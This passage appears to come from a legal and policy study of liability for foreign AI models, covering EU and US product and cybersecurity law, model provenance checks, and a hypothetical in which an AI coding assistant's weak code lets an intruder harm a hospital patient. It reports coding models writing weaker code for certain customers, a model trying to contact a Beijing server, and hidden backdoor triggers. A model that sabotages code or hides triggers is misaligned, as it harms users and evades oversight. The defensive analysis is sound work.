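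Most of these duties do not apply yet. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, but Articles 13(5) and 19 apply only from 11 December 2027. The Commission published its final guidance in July 2026, but the guidance is not legally binding, as the Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group, notes. At that time, the EU had not formally adopted any technical standard under the Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Manufacturers therefore could not yet rely on the presumption of compliance that the law gives products meeting such a standard.

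### Food: checking the supplier

Since 2017, the FDA's Foreign Supplier Verification Program has required American food importers to check their suppliers. The program implements a duty that Congress introduced after the melamine scandal. The importer is the American owner or buyer of the food when it enters the country. If there is none, the foreign owner must name an agent in the United States to take on the role, so someone in the country is always responsible.

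The importer must first do a hazard analysis, which identifies the known or reasonably foreseeable hazards for each type of food, including any that somebody might introduce deliberately for economic gain. An importer of gluten therefore has to ask how a supplier could profit by cheating the protein test, a question ChemNutra apparently never asked. The importer then evaluates the supplier's procedures and safety record and decides how to verify that the supplier controls the hazards. It can audit the plant, sample and test the food, or review the supplier's records. If the supplier is responsible for controlling a hazard that could cause serious illness or death, the importer must normally have the plant audited before the first shipment and every year after that. It can use another method if it explains in writing why that method is adequate.

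Firm A could do a hazard analysis on its own. Published tests have found that some coding models write weaker code for certain customers, so that hazard is known, and poisoned training data is a foreseeable one. Verifying the supplier would be much harder. A developer that has no contract with Firm A has no reason to let it inspect anything, and on-site audits by thousands of downloaders would be impractical. Firm A could still check the developer's public record, including whether it documents its training data, publishes security tests and answers people who report problems. The Qwen team's silence after Hirundo's study is not an admission, but a food importer would count similar silence against a supplier.

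Very small food importers can rely mainly on a written assurance from the supplier. A similar concession would not help a small firm that downloads a model, because open licences usually disclaim all warranties. In practice, Firm A would have to test the model and write down why it thinks the tests are good enough, which the food rules allow as an alternative to an audit.

### Cars: declaring what is inside

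The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, restricts software by its origin. It bars carmakers from knowingly importing or selling passenger cars if the systems that connect the car to the outside world, or drive it automatically, contain covered software from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The software ban starts with model year 2027, which includes cars now reaching showrooms, and a similar ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. Carmakers and hardware importers must submit declarations of conformity and keep the supporting records for ten years. The department had proposed that they also submit a bill of materials, a list of everything in the system, but dropped this from the final rule.

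This comes closer to a substantive check than Article 19 does, because a carmaker cannot honestly sign the declaration without knowing what is in the car. The rule's definition of "knowingly" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a carmaker gains little by not asking. But a true declaration reveals only the software's origin. It would not distinguish between Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2.5, which are both Chinese, although only Qwen3-Coder wrote weaker code for the US government in Booz Allen's tests.

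The rule also exempts open-source software, unless a company has modified it for proprietary purposes and not shared the result. If a rule for AI models copied this exemption, it would exempt a firm that used a downloaded model unchanged but cover Firm A, which fine-tuned its copy and did not share it. That would make some sense, since nobody outside Firm A can examine the altered version.

### Finding out what a model was built from

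A firm can accurately declare a model's origin only if it knows which earlier models it was built from, and the publisher's name is an unreliable guide to this. For example, the American chip company NVIDIA publishes language models called Nemotron. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed a catalogue containing 46 Nemotron models, of which NVIDIA built 27 on weights from Alibaba's Qwen and nine on weights from Meta's Llama. NVIDIA discloses this in its documentation, so these models are well suited to testing whether lineage can still be detected after another company has retrained and renamed a model.

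Chang and colleagues work at the network equipment company Cisco and at VAIL, a firm that identifies models by how they behave. They used both companies' methods. Cisco's method compares the weights themselves, while VAIL's feeds each model the same input and compares the raw scores that it assigns to possible next words. For each Nemotron model, they looked at which other models in the catalogue were most similar, and counted how many of these were Qwen models. The results followed the documented lineage:

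| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of the 15 nearest models, by weights | Qwen share of the 100 nearest models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

These averages would not help a buyer much with a single model. When models were compared by their weights, a Nemotron model built on Qwen had an average of about three Qwen models among its 15 nearest, compared with about two expected by chance. But the number for individual models ranged from one to five, and the range was the same for models built on NVIDIA's own weights. A buyer who found three Qwen models near an unfamiliar model could not tell whether it was built on Qwen or on NVIDIA's own weights.

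Comparing two models directly works much better. Cisco's free tool for this, the Model Provenance Kit, first compares the models' architectures and, if that is inconclusive, examines the weights for patterns that survive fine-tuning. For example, if two developers trained their models independently, the weights in corresponding layers should show almost no correlation. Cisco tested the tool on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated pairs, and it misclassified four. In all four, someone had drastically changed the model, for instance by shrinking it from 12 layers to four. Firm A fine-tuned another organisation's model and released it under a new name, and the tool correctly linked every such model in the test to its original.

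It therefore missed about 7 per cent of the related pairs and wrongly linked none of the unrelated ones. Because the test included only 56 unrelated pairs, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as 5 per cent. At that rate, a firm that compared its model with the roughly 150 base models in Cisco's original database might get seven or eight false matches. The actual number is probably much lower, because Cisco found a wide gap between the scores of most related and unrelated pairs. None of the test cases Cisco describes involves a developer who deliberately altered the weights to hide their origin.

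The tool needs the weights of both models, so Firm A could use it on the copy it downloaded, but Firm B could not use it on Firm A's assistant. Comparing weights can also miss how a behaviour spread. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. The tool would link that model to the base model its weights came from, but it might find no connection with R1.

A confirmed link does not show that a model has inherited any particular fault. Chang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which deliberately planted behaviours survived fine-tuning, but these do not show that every behaviour survives every alteration. In a summary of the study, Cisco says a match is a reason to investigate further, not proof of risk.

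Few firms seem to keep the records that would make this investigation unnecessary. Cisco reports that organisations often download a model, fine-tune it and keep no clear record of what they changed. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and often nobody checks a publisher's claim to have trained one from scratch. There appears to be no reliable count of companies that list the AI models in their products.

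Even a large search of public documents leaves gaps. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other pages. They warn that private deals do not appear in such documents. Free downloads are probably even harder to find, because nobody signs or announces anything.

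The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials, but it need only cover the top-level components. If Firm A downloaded a renamed copy from an anonymous user of Hugging Face, it could list only that copy. Chang and colleagues describe a fuller "model bill of materials". It would record the base model, how each later version was made from it, the main datasets, any models that generated training data or graded answers, the licences, and anyone who can access or update the model after release.

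### What Firm A could do

Firm A could begin by comparing its download with known base models and recording the result, the exact version and its source. It should also check the file against the developer's release, using a digital signature or checksum (a short code that changes if the file does). This would detect tampering by an intermediary, but not a behaviour already present when the developer released the weights.

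Firm A could then ask the developer for documents. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must tell integrators about the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence, technical requirements, capabilities and limitations, and about the type and origin of its training data. The Act's list for integrators does not include the results of security tests, and developers of open-weight models are often exempt from these duties. Firm A can still ask, and a developer that knows about a problem might admit it. If the model is free, though, the developer will most likely not reply, and Firm A will have only a record of its request.

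Firm A should compare code written for its real customers with code written for a neutral customer, and it can attack both, as Hirundo did. It should test the fine-tuned version with the system prompt it will use, because the system prompt brought out the harmful answers in the experiments on conditional misalignment.

Firm A can also limit what the model can access. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) recommends that a model with tools have only the permissions it needs, run in an isolated environment and get a person's approval for important actions. It points out that the same text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. A coding assistant rarely needs to connect to arbitrary servers, so Firm A could block all connections except those to a short list of approved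 servers.

Firm A should log each request and answer, the version of the model that produced the answer, and every command the model runs. The logs may be of little use at first, but if a researcher later publishes a trigger, Firm A can search the logs for affected customers and warn them. Some customers will object to a supplier storing their code, so Firm A may have to delete the logs sooner or keep only part of each exchange.

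The last task is to watch for published findings about the base model and any models it descends from. For a company with one model, this might take an hour a week. DoorDash, with its 25 families of Chinese models, would need to make it part of somebody's job.

The table compares these steps with the behaviours that researchers have reported so far.

| Step | Weaker code for certain customers | Qwen3.8's attempt to reach a Beijing server |
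|---|---|---|
| Trace the lineage | No, but shows which published findings are relevant | The same |
| Obtain the developer's documents | Only if the developer knew and disclosed it | The same |
| Test with real customers' descriptions | Yes, if the firm has customers of the affected kind and runs enough trials | Almost certainly not |
| Limit what the model can reach | No | Yes, it would have blocked the connection |
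| Log behaviour | Only once someone knows what to look for | Yes, if somebody reviews the attempted connections |
| Watch for published findings | Yes, after publication | Yes, from October 2026 |

Limits on access work well against the Qwen3.8 behaviour because Firm A could block every attempt without knowing that any had occurred. These limits do not protect against weak code, because a coding assistant's output is meant to leave the isolated environment. A programmer at Firm B copies the code, including its weakness, into the hospital software.

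Obtaining documents is the step most likely to produce only paperwork. A lineage record is also only paperwork when Firm A writes it, but it becomes useful when someone publishes a finding about a model it lists. A firm that knew its assistant descended from Qwen3-Coder could have learned about the weaker code from Booz Allen or Hirundo without running any tests. A Cursor customer who knew that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 would have found Booz Allen's result for that model mildly reassuring, although Anysphere's further training might have changed the behaviour.

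Only Firm B could have made the check most likely to have protected the patient, which was to attack its finished software with ready-made exploits before selling it. Firm B might well have found the flaw in the part that controls who may edit a record, without needing to know that a model had written the code, let alone which one. Ready-made exploits find only known kinds of flaw, so Firm B would also have needed an experienced person to review the parts of the program on which a patient's safety depends.

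## Compensation under the EU Product Liability Directive

Regulators enforce the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, but neither law compensates the injured patient, who must claim under liability law instead. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's main strict liability rules, the Product Liability Directive of 1985, for products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. It makes software a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Its preamble gives AI systems as an example of software and treats their providers, as defined in the AI Act, as manufacturers.

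### When and where the new rules apply

The new Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. The published text said "after 9 December 2026", which excluded products launched on 9 December itself, and a correction in May 2026 changed the date. The 1985 Directive continues to govern older products, so an assistant that Firm A launched in the summer of 2026 comes under rules that do not mention software. But the new Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the modification arrives as an update. If Firm A replaced the model inside its assistant next spring, it might bring the assistant under the new rules.

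A directive takes effect through national laws. If a country is late in passing them, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim normally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update from the law firm Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing theirs by August. Twelve other countries had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

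*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October and that it applies from 9 December. The Netherlands and Slovakia expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Austria's government still had no bill in parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). The firms in the hospital example are German, so the patient could rely on the new rules if both products came onto the market after those rules took effect.

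### Who has to pay

| Party | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the product | Whenever the product is defective, including because of a component that it built in or agreed to |
| Manufacturer of a component | If the component was defective and made the product defective |
| Importer | If the manufacturer of the product or component is outside the EU |
| Authorised representative | On the same condition |
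| Fulfilment service provider, such as a warehouse that stores and dispatches other firms' goods | Only if the EU has no importer or authorised representative |
| Distributor | Only if the victim cannot identify any of the above in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month |

Online marketplaces have the same liability as distributors if they give consumers the impression that they supply the product themselves or control the seller.

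A victim can claim the full amount from any one of the first four parties, and national law and their contracts determine how they divide the cost among themselves. The fulfilment provider and the distributor are liable only as fallbacks.

The entry for authorised representatives could have a large effect on AI. The Directive defines a representative as anyone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for a manufacturer, which seems to include the representatives that foreign developers appoint under the AI Act. A small firm that agreed to keep a developer's documents for ten years might then be liable for every injury caused by a defect in the model. Such firms may therefore be expensive to hire. And when the AI Act exempts an open-weight developer from appointing a representative, victims lose a possible defendant.

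### Why Firm A is a manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on it. Firm A is the assistant's manufacturer because it developed the assistant and put its name on it. It is therefore liable for a defect in the foreign model, as it would be for a defect in any other component. The Directive's definition of a component includes any "intangible" item, so the patient does not have to prove that a file of weights is software.

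Firm A would be the manufacturer of its assistant even if it had renamed the model and done no training, so the Commission's one-third test under the AI Act is irrelevant here.

Firm A would also be liable if it had built the assistant on the developer's online service. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They cannot use this defence if the defect came from software or a connected digital service within their control, which includes anything they allow a third party to supply. Firm A would therefore have to compensate the victims if the developer changed the model and the new version was dangerous.

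A firm that substantially modifies someone else's finished product also becomes a manufacturer, but it escapes liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part it did not change. Firm A cannot use this defence to argue that the weakness was already in the weights it downloaded, because it is the maker of the assistant. Even a firm that could use the defence would struggle to prove it, because fine-tuning can alter weights throughout the network, which makes an unaffected part hard to identify.

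### Free and open-source models

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the Directive's preamble, posting such software in an open repository does not by itself put it on the market. A university group that publishes a model on Hugging Face and earns nothing from it would owe the patient nothing under the Directive.

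This exemption does not benefit Firm A. Under Recital 15, if a manufacturer builds free, non-commercial software into a commercial product and the software is defective, the victim can claim from that manufacturer but not from whoever made the software. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the government bill behind the new German law, included the same rule. Firm A can therefore be the only party in the chain liable for a component it got for free.

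It is much less clear whether a company such as Alibaba could use the exemption. The preamble treats supply in exchange for a price, or for most uses of personal data, as commercial, which might suggest that a free download is not. But the Directive also covers products that businesses give away, and the preamble gives the example of a sponsoring campaign. Alibaba sells cloud services, and free models may bring it customers, so a court could well decide that publishing Qwen is part of that business. Optional paid services do not end the AI Act's open-source exemption, so a developer could be exempt from most duties under that Act but still liable for injuries under the Directive.

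A defendant might also have to show that an open-weight model is open-source software. The preamble describes such software as having openly shared source code, and a court might not accept weights without training data as equivalent to source code.

### When the importer role still matters

The Directive defines an importer as anyone who "places a product from a third country on the Union market". This is much wider than the AI Act's definition. A German reseller of a Californian coding assistant has no importer duties under the AI Act, because the assistant is not high-risk, but the Directive makes the reseller liable for injuries as though it had built the assistant.

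The domestic cloud host has no role under the AI Act if it offers a bare model, but it may have one under the Directive, which covers software that customers use through the cloud. A host that charges for access is supplying the model commercially, so the open-source exemption probably does not protect it even if the developer gave the model away. The host would then be the importer, unless the developer had already put the model on the EU market. In that case the host would be a distributor, and the patient could claim from it if it could not name either somebody in the EU who is liable or another distributor that supplied it.

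Importers of components are liable too. If an Irish company had licensed the foreign model and supplied it to Firm A, the patient could also claim from the Irish company. If the hospital software itself came from India, the German company that imported it would replace Firm B as the obvious defendant.

The importer rule does not help when a foreign company sells software directly to its customers over the internet. For goods, the fulfilment provider is meant to be liable in such cases, but the definition requires at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, which hardly apply to a download. If Firm B had subscribed to the Californian assistant directly, there might be nobody in the EU to sue over it, though Firm B would still be liable for the hospital software.

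### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so Firm B's own expectations do not matter. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements, recalls, and the effect on the product of any ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the preamble, a security vulnerability can make a product defective.

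Warnings do not make a dangerous product safe, so a line in Firm A's terms saying that generated code may contain errors would not be enough to protect the firm. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the patient could not win just by showing that another model writes safer code.

Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this causes. This passage is about products that learn after the sale, and the weights of a downloaded model normally stay fixed, so Firm A could argue that the passage does not apply. It would gain little, since a danger that was in the product from the start is an ordinary defect.

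The preamble also allows a court to find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as a product already proven defective. This should apply readily to exact copies of a model, but less readily to Firm A's fine-tuned version, which a court might regard as part of a different series.

### Which losses the Directive covers

Only natural persons can claim for their own losses. The Directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work, and to data used even partly for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination.

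In the hospital example, the patient could claim medical costs, lost income and, where national law allows it, compensation for pain and suffering. The hospital could not claim the cost of restoring its records, and Firm B could not claim for the customers it lost. The dosage record is professional data, so its alteration is relevant to the claim only because it led to an injury. If the intruder had only read the records, the patient could not claim anything under the Directive.

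These limits exclude much of what companies use AI models for. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent from the bank JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear any losses the agent causes. A firm that sells such an agent under its own brand in the EU will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it only causes financial loss.

The legal scholar Gerhard Wagner told the German parliament that excluding professional property has absurd results. Wagner (2026), *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner*, gives the example of a road accident caused by a defective product, in which the owner of a private car can claim under the Directive but the owner of a delivery van cannot. A company can still sue if it takes over an injured person's claim by law or contract, as a health insurer might after paying for a patient's treatment.

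No contract or national law can limit what a firm owes a victim, and Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deduction for property damage disappears. Time limits are more of a problem. A victim has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable, but the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product came onto the market. That limit extends to 25 years if the injury is slow to appear, but not if only the defect is. If a hidden behaviour first hurts someone in the eleventh year, that person has no claim unless the firm has substantially modified the product in the meantime, which would restart the ten-year period.

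### Getting the evidence

The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to create new documents by compiling information it already has, and the court can require it to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

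The patient could ask Firm A for the weights, the system prompt, the test results, and any records of the model's origin and its outputs for Firm B. Firm A would have to produce only what it has, and it has never had the developer's training data. The Directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so the patient would have to sue the developer to get its files, or use another route if national law provides one.

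If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective. It also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or obviously malfunctions in normal use. Wagner points out that the presumption about safety rules is inconsistent with another part of the Directive, which treats a lack of legally required safety as a defect in itself. He expects that the EU's Court of Justice will have to resolve this.

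Once the victim has established a defect, the court presumes the causal link if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. In technically complex cases, the court also presumes the defect or the causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and would face excessive difficulties in proving it despite disclosure. The preamble names machine learning as a possible source of such difficulties and adds that the victim need not explain how the AI system works. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. Reed Smith reports that draft laws in Finland and Sweden set a lower bar than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive.

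### The development-risk defence and an undetectable trigger

A firm is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so Firm A cannot meet it by showing that its staff were inexperienced or that tests were expensive.

A political trigger like those CrowdStrike found would plainly be discoverable. A planted trigger can be much harder to find. If it consists of 12 random letters and digits, with capitals and small letters counting separately, the number of possibilities is:

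62^12 ≈ 3.2 × 10^21

Testing them all at a million a second would take about 100 million years. But Firm A would have to prove that no other accessible method, including direct examination of the weights, would have worked. Experts disagree about how much such methods can find, and any doubt would count against Firm A because it has the burden of proof.

Researchers have known for years that models can contain hidden triggers, even if nobody could have found this one. Perhaps the most important open question for AI is whether that general knowledge rules out the defence. In 2001, the English High Court considered the same point under the 1985 Directive in a case about blood infected with hepatitis C. The suppliers knew that some bags would be infected but could not tell which, and the court refused them the defence because the risk was known. A court that followed this reasoning would probably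 refuse it to Firm A too. Firm A could reply that the Directive's test is whether "the defectiveness" was discoverable, and that a theoretical possibility is different from a risk that doctors had already seen in patients.

German courts also restrict the defence. According to Wagner, the Federal Court of Justice allows it for faults in design or instructions but not for manufacturing faults, which affect individual items. A behaviour in every copy of a model looks like a design fault. If someone had tampered only with the copy that Firm A downloaded, the behaviour would look more like a manufacturing fault, and Firm A could not use the defence. Wagner knows of no manufacturer that has used the defence successfully in Germany in 40 years.

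The defence also depends on the date at which the state of knowledge is assessed. Under the German bill, that is when the manufacturer's control of the product ends, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If Firm A runs the assistant as an online service, it never gives up control, so the defence would be of little use against injuries that occur after a researcher publishes the trigger.

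#### What the developer secretly knew

If the developer knew about the behaviour and did not disclose it, a confidential memo recording that knowledge would not in itself defeat Firm A's defence, because only accessible knowledge counts. But the memo might show how the developer found out. If the developer's staff discovered the behaviour by running tests that anyone with the weights could have run, the defect was discoverable, and Firm A loses the defence even if it never saw the memo. If the developer knew only because it had planted the trigger, the memo is not evidence that an outsider could have found it, and Firm A can still argue that the defect was undiscoverable.

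Read literally, the test would let the developer use the same argument, because the defendant's own knowledge is irrelevant. A court seems very unlikely to accept this from a company that deliberately created the hazard, and the patient could also sue the developer under national law for intentional harm.

An importer is less likely to be excused for missing published findings than unpublished ones, even if the publication is obscure. In the 1997 case that established the accessibility test, the Court's Advocate General gave the example of an academic in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal, and said a European manufacturer could not be expected to know of the research. That argument would be weak for a firm that chose a Chinese model and can translate the article in seconds.

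#### Countries without the defence

Some EU countries limit the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Finland does not allow it, Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany excludes it for genetically modified products. Luxembourg also excluded it under the 1985 Directive. The new Directive allows countries to keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Countries can introduce new exclusions only for specific categories of product, in the public interest and after notifying the Commission. AI models could in principle be such a category. Wagner argues that exclusions for particular products are hard to justify, because the same reasoning would apply to every manufacturer.

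### The patient's claim against Firm B

The patient should sue Firm B first. It made the hospital software, and the injury is clearly a kind of damage that the Directive covers. The software let an intruder edit a dosage, so it was far less safe than the public can expect hospital software to be. The patient can show this without mentioning AI. If the software also broke a mandatory security rule, the court would presume that it was defective.

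Causation is not difficult to prove either, because tampering with records is an expected result of a fault in the access checks. The intruder's involvement does not reduce Firm B's liability to the victim, since a manufacturer remains fully liable when a third party's act contributes to the harm. The preamble gives the exploitation of a security vulnerability as an example. The same applies if the hospital carelessly failed to install an update that Firm B had supplied, although Firm B could then argue that the updated software was not defective. Only the fault of the victim, or of someone the victim is responsible for, can reduce the award.

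Firm B could not use the development-risk defence, since an ordinary attack on the finished software would probably have revealed the hole. Although an assistant wrote the code, Firm B is liable for it because it put the code in its product. The patient has a strong claim and, if Firm B can pay, does not need to sue anyone else.

### The patient's claim against Firm A

If Firm B is insolvent, the patient will have to pursue Firm A, which is much harder. The patient must establish that Firm A's assistant wrote the faulty code, and Firm B may have kept no record of this. Because the assistant is not a component of the hospital software, the patient must also prove that the assistant itself was defective.

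Firm A's best argument is that the assistant produced only information. Under the preamble, information is not a product, and "the mere source code of software" counts as information. The Court of Justice had already held that an incorrect health tip does not make the newspaper that printed it a defective product. Wagner applies this to chatbots and concludes that a firm is not liable under product liability law for a chatbot's wrong medical advice, even if someone is hurt. Firm A would argue that its assistant likewise wrote text, which a programmer was free to reject.

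The patient could reply that source code differs from advice because a computer runs it, rather than a reader acting on it. According to the preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution", and the assistant was malfunctioning when it produced the code. This reply is more persuasive if the assistant is an agent that edits and deploys programs itself, because then no reader comes between the output and the harm. If a programmer at Firm B copied and approved each passage, the outcome is very uncertain.

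If the court accepts that the assistant's output can make it defective, the patient must decide how to describe the defect. The choice affects every later step:

| | "It writes insecure code too often" | "It writes weaker code for hospitals" |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a defect? | Doubtful, since people know that coding models make mistakes | More likely, since nobody would expect it |
| Did it cause the injury? | Easier to show | Hard to show |
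| Could anyone have discovered it? | Yes, with ordinary tests | Yes, if someone thought of comparing hospitals with other customers |

Causation is the main weakness of the narrower description. With a gap like the one Hirundo measured between American and Chinese contractors, the chance that the bias caused any particular flaw would be only about 16 per cent. Even the presumption for complex cases requires a likely causal link, and 16 per cent is not likely on any ordinary reading. The patient would have a stronger case if a trigger raised the failure rate from 10 to 70 per cent, because the chance that it caused a particular failure would then be about 86 per cent.

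The broader description avoids this problem, but the patient would have to persuade a court that the public can expect more from coding assistants than they currently deliver. The court might agree if Firm A had advertised the assistant for medical software, since it must consider how a product is presented and who its intended users are.

The patient could also claim against the developer as the maker of a defective component, unless the open-source exemption applies. A Chinese developer might rely on the rule that a firm is not liable if the defect is due to the product's compliance with legal requirements. CrowdStrike suggested that DeepSeek's insecure code was a by-product of training to comply with Chinese law. The Directive does not say whether foreign law counts. Even if it does, the preamble requires compliance to be "precisely the reason" for the defect, and Chinese law does not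 require models to write insecure code.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive leaves to national law

In 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people claiming under national negligence law. It would have given victims access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

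The patient loses little from the withdrawal. The proposed right to evidence would have applied only to high-risk systems, which Firm A's assistant is not, and the new Product Liability Directive offers similar help without requiring proof of fault. The withdrawal matters more to people whose losses the Directive excludes, such as a victim of discrimination or the owner of the delivery van. They must rely on contracts or national law, including negligence, without the Directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions.

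How well negligence law protects them depends on the country. In Germany, it covers professional property. Under a 1968 German judgment about contaminated poultry vaccine, once the victim shows that a defect caused the damage, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault. Firm A might be able to prove this with good records of sensible tests. The main German negligence provision generally does not cover purely financial loss, so the hospital would have to claim the cost of the disruption under its contract with Firm B.

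Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive the proposal. Socialists and Greens want a new liability law, while the centre-right says the AI Act is enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the case for a new law with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI value chain. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants the law to cover testing and development as well. The Product Liability Directive applies only to products on the EU market or in commercial use there, so it would probably not cover an injury that a model caused while its developer was still testing it abroad.

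## When the foreign developer cannot be sued or made to pay

Suppose Firm B is insolvent and Firm A has paid the patient €1 million. Firm A may well have a right to recover that money from the foreign developer whose model wrote the weak code. To collect it, Firm A has to get the developer into court, win, and find assets that a court can seize.

### Suing a developer abroad

The claim needs a court with jurisdiction over the developer. When the defendant is outside the EU, German courts mostly apply Germany's own jurisdiction rules, which let them hear claims for wrongs that caused harm in Germany. The patient could probably sue the developer there directly, but it is less certain that Firm A's reimbursement claim counts as a claim for such a wrong. German courts can also hear money claims against a foreign company with assets in Germany if the dispute has enough connection with the country.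 This might help against Alibaba, which runs data centres in Frankfurt, but the assets must belong to the defendant, not a subsidiary.

American courts ask whether the foreign company aimed its business at the state where the claimant is suing. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker lost four fingers in a metal-cutting machine made in England. The maker sold it through an independent American distributor, which had since gone bankrupt. The Supreme Court ruled that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction over the maker because it had not sought business specifically in that state. A developer that uploads weights for anyone to download could make the same argument, but one that sells subscriptions to customers in the state would find it much harder.

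The developer must then receive the court papers. For a Chinese company, the claimant normally sends a formal request, with a Chinese translation, to an authority in Beijing under the 1965 Hague Service Convention. China does not accept service by post. The process often takes many months, and the authority can refuse if it thinks delivery would harm China's sovereignty or security. If no proof of delivery arrives within six months, courts in many countries may give judgment by default.

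If the developer does defend the case, Firm A has to prove its claim, and much of the evidence will be on the developer's computers. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval.

A German judgment has no force in China until a Chinese court recognises it. China has no treaty with Germany or the United States on recognising judgments, so its courts require reciprocity, which roughly means that the other country would recognise a Chinese judgment. A court in Wuhan enforced a Californian judgment in 2017, and China's Supreme People's Court has since relaxed the reciprocity test. But courts can still refuse on grounds of public policy, and a judgment that a leading Chinese company had hidden a hazard in its model would be hard to enforce. Taishan, the drywall maker, resisted American courts for years even though they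 could threaten its business in the United States.

California courts, by contrast, normally enforce foreign money judgments under a state statute, with exceptions such as fraud and unfair procedure. Firm A would therefore have a much better chance of collecting from a Californian developer.

These risks multiply. If Firm A had a 70 per cent chance of success with each of jurisdiction, service, judgment and enforcement, its overall chance would be:

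0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

Firm A would also have paid lawyers in two countries. It could avoid most of the procedural trouble by suing in China, the developer's home country. China's Civil Code lets a seller that has compensated a victim recover from the producer responsible for the defect. But Firm A would have to persuade a Chinese court that a free file of weights is a product, and that the Chinese company is to blame for what a German firm did with it.

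### American sellers and the missing manufacturer

Many American states have "innocent seller" laws, which exempt shops from the usual strict liability of commercial sellers if they only passed on a sealed product. Under two of these laws, for example, a shop loses this protection when the maker cannot be sued or made to pay.

Under section 82.003 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code, a seller that did not manufacture the product is not liable unless the claimant proves an exception. The exceptions include that the seller altered the product and the alteration caused the harm, that the seller actually knew of the defect, and that the manufacturer is insolvent or not subject to the court's jurisdiction. Texas makes lack of jurisdiction easier to prove for foreign manufacturers. If the claimant serves a non-resident manufacturer through the Texas secretary of state and the manufacturer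 fails to respond, the court must presume that it lacks jurisdiction unless the seller can bring the manufacturer into the case.

Washington State's law, section 7.72.040 of its Revised Code, goes further. A seller takes on the manufacturer's liability if no solvent manufacturer can be served with process, or if the court finds it "highly probable" that the claimant could not enforce a judgment against any manufacturer. If a Chinese developer appeared in court and lost but had no assets in America, the seller would still have to pay. A seller also takes on the manufacturer's liability if it marketed the product under its own brand.

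An American Firm A would gain little from either law. It designed and assembled the assistant, which would probably make it a manufacturer in Texas, and its brand would be enough to give it a manufacturer's liability in Washington. The laws matter more to a firm that resells a foreign assistant unchanged. They protect that firm only while the developer can be brought to court, so it has a reason to find out beforehand whether the developer has an American office and money.

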